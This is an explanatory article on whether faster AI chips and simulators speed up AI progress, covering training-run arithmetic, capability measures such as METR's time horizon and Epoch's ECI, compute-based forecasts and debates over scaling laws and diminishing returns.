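# Do faster accelerators and faster simulation speed up AI progress?

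## What a training cycle is and what faster hardware and simulation change

Modern AI systems learn from examples and from practice, and both take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Developers run it on accelerators, which are chips built for neural network calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Systems that have to act, like robots and self-driving cars, can also practise in a simulator, a program that imitates the real world and often runs faster than real time. Chips and simulators get faster from year to year. Researchers disagree about whether AI improves faster as a result, partly because calculation is only one part of the work and partly because each further gain in ability has tended to require more computation than the last.

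AI development runs in cycles. Researchers test new ideas on small models, use the ones that work in one large training run, train the resulting model further through practice, then test and release it. They start the next cycle with what they have learned.

### From idea to release

Beam, a language model that the company Reflection AI announced in October 2026, is a convenient specimen, because Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives chip counts and durations for the big steps. An idea, at the start of such a cycle, might be a different mix of training text or a small change to the network's design. Reflection AI tried each one on a ladder of small models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before it committed to a final model with 23.4 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network; the active ones take part in processing any given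 piece of text.)

Small trials need little training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute grows with both the model's size and the amount of training text, so a model a tenth as large, trained on a tenth as much text, needs about a hundredth of the compute. Experiment compute is the compute a developer uses for trials and development, as opposed to the final training run of a released model.

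To judge a trial, Reflection AI first fitted a scaling law to its existing recipe. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size and data, though this one used only compute. The team then estimated how much compute the old recipe would have needed to match the new one's error. If it would have needed 10% more, the change raised algorithmic efficiency by 10%, because algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Reflection AI treated differences under 5% as noise. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which puts better methods and more arithmetic on one scale.

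Next, developers rehearse the large run at reduced scale to check that speed, memory use and error match expectations, then start the full run. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text, and each error slightly adjusts its parameters. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. The model then trained for nearly four more days on longer and more specialised text.

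In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to good results more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. Beam produced over 100 million rollouts in about four weeks on roughly 10,500 chips, which brings these stages alone to almost eight weeks.

Simulators are mainly used at this stage, because a model that learns by acting needs an environment to act in. Practice on real roads or with real robots is slow, and mistakes are expensive. A language model that writes software can use a simpler substitute. Reflection AI gave Beam sandboxes, which are disposable computing environments that contain a task's files and tools and stand in for a programmer's own machine.

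METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the thousand or so runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day. Broken infrastructure, checks for cheating and human review stretch the process to at least one to two weeks. Faster chips would do little to reduce most of these delays.

### How long a run takes

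For a single training run, the relation between hardware and wall-clock time (time as it passes for the people waiting) is simple division:

wall-clock time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' advertised peak performance that they achieve. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) explains that it stays well below 100% because memory, networks and software slow the arithmetic, and cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

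At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second together deliver 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on these chips takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

Real runs can take longer than the equation predicts. Beam's pretraining used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at the usual count of six operations per active parameter per token. With the peak speed and 18% average utilisation that Reflection AI reports, the equation gives 15.5 days, but the run took 21.9 calendar days. Most of the gap is time that didn't contribute to the finished model, since only 77% of the calendar time went into training steps that were kept. The job had to recover from 103 interruptions, a typical restart took about an hour, and the cluster was used for other work for 1.7 days.

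An older estimate shows the role of utilisation more clearly. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) projected a run of 84 days on 3,072 of Nvidia's A100 chips, at 52% of their peak speed. By the equation, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Beam's total. Beam had twice as many chips, each rated about seven times as fast, so at equal utilisation it would have finished in about a fourteenth of the time. It took a little over a quarter. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a projection and Beam's design needs more traffic between chips than a conventional network does, but it is a reason not to infer progress from a chip's rated speed alone.

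### Three things to do with a faster chip

Suppose a chip twice as fast comes out at the same price, so the old budget still buys 10,000 of them. Suppose also that utilisation stays at 40%, which is a generous assumption. People tend to describe three different outcomes as training becoming "twice as fast".

With the new chips, the developer can finish the same run in 14.5 days instead of 29, or do about 25 runs a year, one after another, instead of 12. It could also split the new cluster in half and run two experiments side by side. Each would still take 29 days, but the developer would get twice as many results. Or it can use the whole cluster for a single 29-day run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That should give a better model, though with diminishing returns, since each further unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the one before.

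Developers choose which of these happens, and they can choose differently for different parts of the cycle, using faster hardware to finish small trials sooner and to make the final run larger. For final runs, they have clearly tended to choose size. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold every year from 2010 to 2024, through a combination of longer runs, more chips and faster chips. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained it in 2017 on 8 GPUs for 12 hours. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months. Final runs have become longer even as chips have improved, so their length is a poor measure of the benefit of better hardware.

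The thought experiment of the doubled chip is a simplification in another way, since it isolates speed, while actual capacity also grows with the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In one recent quarter, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the quarter before, with twice the total computing power, so the average chip was only about a fifth faster.

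### Throughput, latency and simulated time

Running two jobs side by side raises throughput, the amount of work finished per hour, but doesn't change latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to end. In Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection AI completed a hundred million rollouts in four weeks, about 40 per second, by keeping up to 110,000 of them going at once. The median rollout still took about 12 minutes. Adding chips allows more rollouts to run in parallel but does not by itself shorten any one of them.

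The same distinction applies to simulators, though a single speed figure can hide it. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of simulated experience that a simulator produces per second of wall-clock time. A driving simulator with a factor of 50 produces 50 hours of driving in an hour. Together, 50 copies of a simulator that runs at ordinary speed produce the same amount. But a ten-minute drive takes 12 seconds in the fast simulator and ten minutes in each slow copy, which matters whenever one round of practice has to build on the last. A claim about simulation speed is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the figure is for one simulated world or the total across many. Sandboxes like Beam's mostly can't run faster than real time, because they run real programs.

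### Measuring progress

Judging whether any of this speeds up AI progress requires a measure of capability over time. Two measures are widely used, and both have weaknesses that matter for this question.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, runs a model on the same tasks, fits a curve of the model's success against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model works; models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon.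 OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time horizon does not carry over to other work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for operating a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter. A more serious problem is the shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite that month, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so the curve for a very capable model rests on few data points. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The human times are also noisy. One correction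 that METR (2026) tried would lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The time horizon is still good evidence of very large growth since 2019, but it cannot currently show whether the newest models are above or below the old trend, which is the most important thing to know after a jump in hardware.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids a fixed ceiling by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's description of the method, into a single score per model. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts

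expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Overlaps between benchmarks then link models that no single test could compare. In Epoch AI's data the original GPT-4, at an ECI of about 126, solved 92% of a set of school-level word problems and 1% of a set of competition problems. GPT-5, at 150, solved 87% of the competition problems and 25% of FrontierMath's three easier tiers, which are harder still.

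Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is "15% more capable". Scores can shift when new results come in, and developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI also notes that, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can therefore be the same progress, so anyone who claims an acceleration should say which scale they are using. Agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both depend on tests with checkable answers. Neither measure separates the part of a gain that came from faster chips from the part that came from better methods, more money or more people.

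There are broadly three views on how much faster hardware and simulation help. The first is that computing power sets the pace of AI progress, so faster chips and simulators speed it up. The second is that each further gain takes so much more computing than the last that the extra speed mostly goes into maintaining the pace. The third is that progress is limited by the slowest step in the cycle, which may be a human decision, a long test or a task that takes real time, and that faster chips don't speed up that step. These views differ on how much better hardware shortens a training run, how long a run should last, what fast simulation has achieved, how much practice has to happen in real time, and whether small, quick trials can replace large ones and speed up research as a whole.

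## The view that computing power sets the pace

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a wide margin. He attributed this to the steadily falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case the main way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But he argued that far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and simpler methods that can use it then overtake the carefully crafted ones.

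In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero that combined search with self-play (learning by playing against themselves). In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods that relied on hand-coded knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract.

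Sutton picked these examples to make a point and didn't try to measure anything. He also claimed only that extra computation helps methods that can use it, which is narrower than "more compute means better AI". He named only two families of methods that seem able to use it without limit, search and learning, and people still had to invent them.

### Faster hardware in the history of AI

The move of neural-network training onto graphics chips illustrates this mechanism. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, moved training from ordinary processors to an Nvidia graphics card with 240 small cores. The card didn't help much by default, because moving data in and out of its memory took far longer than the calculations. Multiplying two large matrices took about 20 milliseconds, and only 0.5% of that time was spent on the calculation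 itself. So they rewrote the training to keep the whole network on the card and load examples in big batches. Standard networks then trained 12 to 72 times faster, and the largest gained most. A network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks.

Comparable networks at the time had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. The faster hardware therefore let researchers train networks that had been impractical before, as well as saving them time.

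Three years later Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network with 60 million parameters, on 1.2 million pictures, which took five to six days on two graphics cards. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), they wrote that the cards' memory and how long they were willing to train limited the network's size. In an early, narrower version of Sutton's argument, they added that they could improve their results simply by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

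In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure the effect. They used decades of records from several fields to compare performance with the computing power behind it.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% |
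| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |

(Elo is a rating scale for players. Someone with a 240-point advantage can expect to take about 80% of the points in a match.)

In each of the four fields, every tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount. Steady progress therefore requires exponential growth in computing power, which these fields had for a long time. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 34 points a year, and the programs actually gained 37.6.

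The percentages in the last column measure how closely performance follows computing power, but two things that both rise for decades will follow each other closely whatever the cause. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, running on a single 1994 desktop processor, would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached it by checking 200 million positions a second. That is a huge improvement from software alone, even though the figure for chess is 88%. Go programs also improved sharply in 2006 because of a new search method. The protein figure deserves little weight because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to work out the compute.

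Their better argument for cause and effect comes from engineers who tested it. To find out whether a computer twice as fast would improve forecasts, the US weather agency can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two. The results inform decisions about funding new machines. When Deep Blue's designers planned their hardware, they expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, close to what Thompson and colleagues later found. So computing power does cause improvement in these fields, though how much of the total improvement it caused is less certain.

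### A model of time horizons and compute

Epoch AI took the same position on current systems in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), crediting growth in compute with much of the progress so far. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker present the most explicit version, a model, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They start from two trends between 2019 and 2025. METR's time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate, and OpenAI's total compute for research and development (training plus experiments) did roughly the same.

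The model first links the time horizon to effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. The next equation describes where better algorithms come from:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is experiment compute, and k, λ and β are positive constants. More experiments make methods improve faster. A sits in the denominator because researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. If experiment compute keeps growing at a steady rate, these two forces come into balance, and A also grows at a steady rate:

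growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

With compute growing as fast as it has, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A gets halfway to this balance within months, so they ignore the delay. Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate g, then

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

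Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily, γ must have stayed roughly constant, and the model assumes it will continue to. The coefficient of g is then constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its exponential growth rate halves, and a horizon that used to double every seven months will double every 14.

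Much of the argument depends on the second equation, which leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers always have more ideas than they have the compute to test. They say they chose this assumption partly to keep the mathematics simple, and acknowledge that it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems take over AI research and drive rapid progress without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, if hiring continues as before. This suggests that leaving out human labour makes little difference at recent growth rates, but it doesn't cover the case where AI systems do the research and the supply of labour grows explosively.

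The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in 2025, in which compute grows at its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. It puts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period. The delays also grow if γ falls as models get larger, in which case a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

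Chip progress affects these forecasts by lowering the price of computation. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the number of operations a dollar buys will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. If progress is slower, the same spending buys less compute and the milestones are delayed further.

### How fast compute is growing

The supply of compute is still growing very quickly, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It also estimates that the capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

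These figures mostly measure peak arithmetic performance, but running a model depends on more than arithmetic. Epoch AI found that over one recent year, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The difference matters for reinforcement learning, because much of the work is running the model to produce rollouts.

The relevant figure for the model above is the leading developers' compute, which has grown faster than the world's. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The electrical capacity of its data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts over the same period.

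Comparing those two increases gives a rough idea of how much improvements in chips contributed. Computing power rose 17-fold and electrical power rose 9.5-fold, so computing power per watt rose by a factor of about 1.8 in two years. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total growth, and the rest came from building more capacity. If the Whitfill model is right, a seven-month doubling time would have stretched to nearly nine months had OpenAI built the same data centres with chips that never improved. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth of training compute since 2010 mainly to larger supercomputers.

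The leading developers' compute can't grow faster than the world's total forever. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only about 20–30% of the world's operational AI compute, which leaves room to take a larger share. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Within five years, they would use about 80% of the world's compute. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the world can build more, so the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled is a realistic scenario.

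Measured capability has also grown, with ECI scores rising 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about two and a half years, or roughly 10 points a year. At 3.3 times a year, the world's stock of compute would have grown about 20-fold in the same period. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in chess, where scores rose steadily as compute grew exponentially. The pattern alone is weak evidence that compute caused the rise.

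### Everything else grew too

While compute grew, AI companies also hired more researchers, raised more money, collected more data and built on a growing body of published ideas. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to the figure that Whitfill and colleagues use. If several inputs all grow exponentially, any one of them will fit the trend in capability about equally well. When time horizons and compute both rise steadily, years of data give only one number, the ratio of the two growth rates. That ratio can't show what would happen if compute slowed and the other inputs kept growing.

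AI progress also increases compute, so some of the recent growth in compute is a result of earlier progress. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $105 billion in August 2026.

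To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way. For most of them, the researchers estimated time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, with a similar slope in both families. One shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the groups, and for 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The line flattens somewhat at the top, and two families are a small sample. The researchers call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

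Another analysis, by the blogger tmychow in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, extrapolated the trend across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months. It found that GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, did at least as well as the trend implied.

This evidence for a real effect of training compute is much better than the historical correlation. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the slope, γ, at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by a little under three. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, bigger training runs alone would have roughly doubled the horizon every year, whereas its seven-month doubling time means that it more than tripled.

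Better methods must account for the rest, around 40% of the growth on an exponential scale. The model's second equation attributes those methods to compute as well, but the comparison of model families can't test this because it holds methods fixed. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a confidence interval that works out to roughly 2 to 37. There is therefore fairly direct evidence that training compute matters, but the claim that experiment compute sets the pace of new ideas is still mostly an assumption.

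### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 looks like a counterexample to this view. OpenAI had trained each numbered generation of GPT on about 100 times as much compute as the one before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* It probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues from indirect evidence. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

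In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, like GPT-5, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some of the models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat their rivals.

Epoch AI's explanation is that a new method changed where compute was most useful. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on all later training. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI gives a rough example of a developer who had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. It made sense to scale up later training, the cheaper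 part, as far as possible before paying for a larger model.

Defenders of the compute view reply that the count should include all the compute used to develop a model, not just the final training run. Based on press reports of OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. On this account, the developers found the more efficient method by using compute for experiments, as the Whitfill model implies.

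The reply is plausible, but it makes the view harder to test. The size of a final training run is a fairly specific quantity, and it can fall while everything else rises, as it did here. A company's total research compute rises and falls with its staff and money, so it is close to a measure of the company's whole research effort. That again makes it hard to separate the effect of compute from that of the other inputs.

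Epoch AI also gives three reasons why OpenAI didn't apply the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI was short of compute for experiments, it didn't yet have the high-quality practice data it would have needed, and it was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. Faster chips would have eased the compute shortage and saved some time, but people would still have had to design and collect the data.

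## The view that each further gain costs more

Supporters of the second view accept that computing power drives progress but expect faster chips mostly to maintain its pace. Their main evidence is scaling laws, which quantify how much more compute each gain takes.

### Power laws

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, the usual measure of error, is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, writes the basic scaling law as

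L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, a sentence that begins "She ordered a" can continue in many ways. The loss above the floor is called reducible error. A and a are positive constants, which researchers estimate by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. A relationship of this shape is called a power law. The exponent a is small for language models.

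To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply compute by some factor k for which k^(−a) = 1/2, so

k = 2^(1/a)

Each halving of the error takes 1/a doublings of compute, wherever the developer starts. If the first halving takes 100 times the original compute, the second takes 10,000 times and removes half as much error.

### A millionfold or a hundredfold

Estimates of the exponent differ a lot. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported an exponent of about 0.05 for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. At that value, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or roughly a millionfold increase. The paper's formula had no minimum loss, although the paper noted that the curve had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

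Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and included a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The first fraction shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as it reads more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade one against the other. With the best trade-off, both fractions shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the exponent for compute is

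a = αβ ÷ (α + β)

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates that the reducible error falls with model size with an exponent α of 0.34, and with training data with an exponent β of 0.28. If compute is split optimally between the two, the error falls with compute with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues' millionfold figure is for halving the whole loss, while Hoffmann and colleagues' ninetyfold figure is for halving only the reducible part, above the floor. This difference explains much of the gap between them. If 30% of a model's loss is reducible, removing a tenth of that part lowers the whole loss by only 3%, so a curve fitted without a floor will have a much smaller exponent.

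Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, checked whether this could explain the difference. They started from a curve like Hoffmann and colleagues' and simulated the earlier study's conditions by using small models, leaving out the floor, and not counting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. This roughly reproduced the earlier exponent, so the two papers disagree much less about how models behave than it appears from their headline numbers.

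The 2022 fit also contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got different values, and the original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The reported margins of error were a sign of the mistake, because margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

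| Fit | Floor | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Reducible error removed by doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times | 3.4% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.15 | About 90 times | 10% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.18 | About 50 times | 12% |

The re-fit is the most credible of the three. It matches the data better, and it implies that compute is best used with about 20 training tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods also suggested. Their faulty fit implied about 70. But the largest model behind any of these numbers had 16 billion parameters, so applying the formulas to today's models is an extrapolation, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the trend bends as models grow.

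Faster chips provide more compute, but there is no obvious reason why they would improve the exponent, which may depend partly on language itself. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted exponents from two properties of text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely matched the results of training models on two datasets. The theory covers only the case where the amount of text limits performance, so it doesn't establish what determines the exponent for compute.

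### What twice the compute buys

The developer with the doubled chip could use the extra speed to train with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. According to the re-fit, the best model for the smaller budget has a loss of about 1.91, of which 0.095 is reducible. Doubling the compute removes 12% of the reducible part, which lowers the loss to 1.90. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.8% to 14.9%.

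The law with the millionfold figure predicts a bigger improvement here, a 3.4% fall in the whole loss, compared with 0.6% in the re-fit. The re-fit's fiftyfold increase in compute halves only the part of the loss that more compute can remove. If the re-fit is right, even infinite compute would lower this model's loss by only 5%.

The same formula shows why supporters of this view think hardware gains maintain the pace of progress rather than raise it. When training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has recently, the reducible error halves about every two and a half years. If compute grew only because chips doubled in speed every two years, each halving would take 11 years. In both cases the halving time stays constant, and it gets shorter only if the growth rate of compute rises.

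### Error, usefulness and cost

Whether this is bad news depends on how valuable a given reduction in loss is. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for pessimism, and part of the case against it, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), released by the research organisation Forethought.

Ord's main claim is that, under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which he defines as one divided by the loss. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that quickly. Ord cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but he argues that they reduce the compute needed at every level of accuracy without making it grow less steeply.

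The 20th power is too pessimistic for reducible error, where the later fits imply roughly the sixth power. Ord says the 2022 results make things worse because their curve bends away from a power law. But a floor of irreducible error would produce that kind of bend by itself, so the bend isn't clear evidence that reducible error is getting harder to remove.

Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and he thinks progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures. But he thinks usefulness may grow much faster than the technical measures. In the re-fit, 70 times the compute removes a little over half of the reducible error, which lowers the total loss by only about 5% between GPT-3 and GPT-4. People who used both models noticed a far larger difference. Ord concludes that AI progress is impressive over time, even if it is unimpressive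 relative to the resources used.

In *Scaling AI* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn measured usefulness more directly by converting OpenAI's scaling results for programming problems into training costs and success rates. A model that cost $10 million to train would solve about 64% of the problems, and a $100 million model about 74%. Extrapolating much further, he estimated that a trillion-dollar model would solve only about 91%.

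The best system at the time already scored 94.4%. Its developers had adapted GPT-4, which Lohn assumed had cost $100 million. Lohn uses this to show that ingenuity can beat spending, but it also limits what we can infer about progress from his own curve, which describes what happens if developers change only the scale.

Lohn also argues that larger models cost more to run as well as to train. He estimates that 100 times the training budget produces a model that costs about 10 times as much to operate, so customers may prefer small models. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the smallest version of Meta's first LLaMA model had 25 times as many downloads as the largest. That sample leaves out the most capable commercial models, as Lohn acknowledges, so it may understate demand for them.

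Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her evidence concerns how useful models are. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon model, with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker also found a systematic trend of this kind in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, as Dubach (2026) recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

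Her examples show convincingly that a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can use a lot of compute by training on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues had already shown this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on a large range of tests, using the same compute, though Gopher had four times as many parameters. Comparing a new small model with an old large one also mixes the effect of scale with several years of better methods. Within a single family, larger models still do better.

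Hooker also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on the tasks people care about. Other work supports her. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that pretraining loss and task performance are surprisingly well correlated, though far from perfectly, and that performance on some tasks jumps suddenly or even gets worse with scale. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue that we can test the claim that error falls as a power law, but not the claim that new abilities will emerge, because nobody has specified which abilities or when.

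This also weakens the pessimists' argument. If the loss doesn't determine what a model can do, a flattening loss curve doesn't show that gains in usefulness are slowing.

### Diminishing returns and falling below the curve

In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner argued in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that language models were gaining less and less from extra data. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks wouldn't know even twice as much after reading a hundred more. He cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's new model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

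The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the beginning, and that researchers had measured how quickly and used those measurements to plan their models. He argued there, and in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, that only a result worse than the known power laws predict would be news. He listed several things that the rumours about Orion could mean. The training run might have failed, the model might predict text as well as expected but do no better on useful tasks, or the developers might not have scaled up very far. He wrote that subtle gains would be unsurprising if the new model had only ten times GPT-4's compute.

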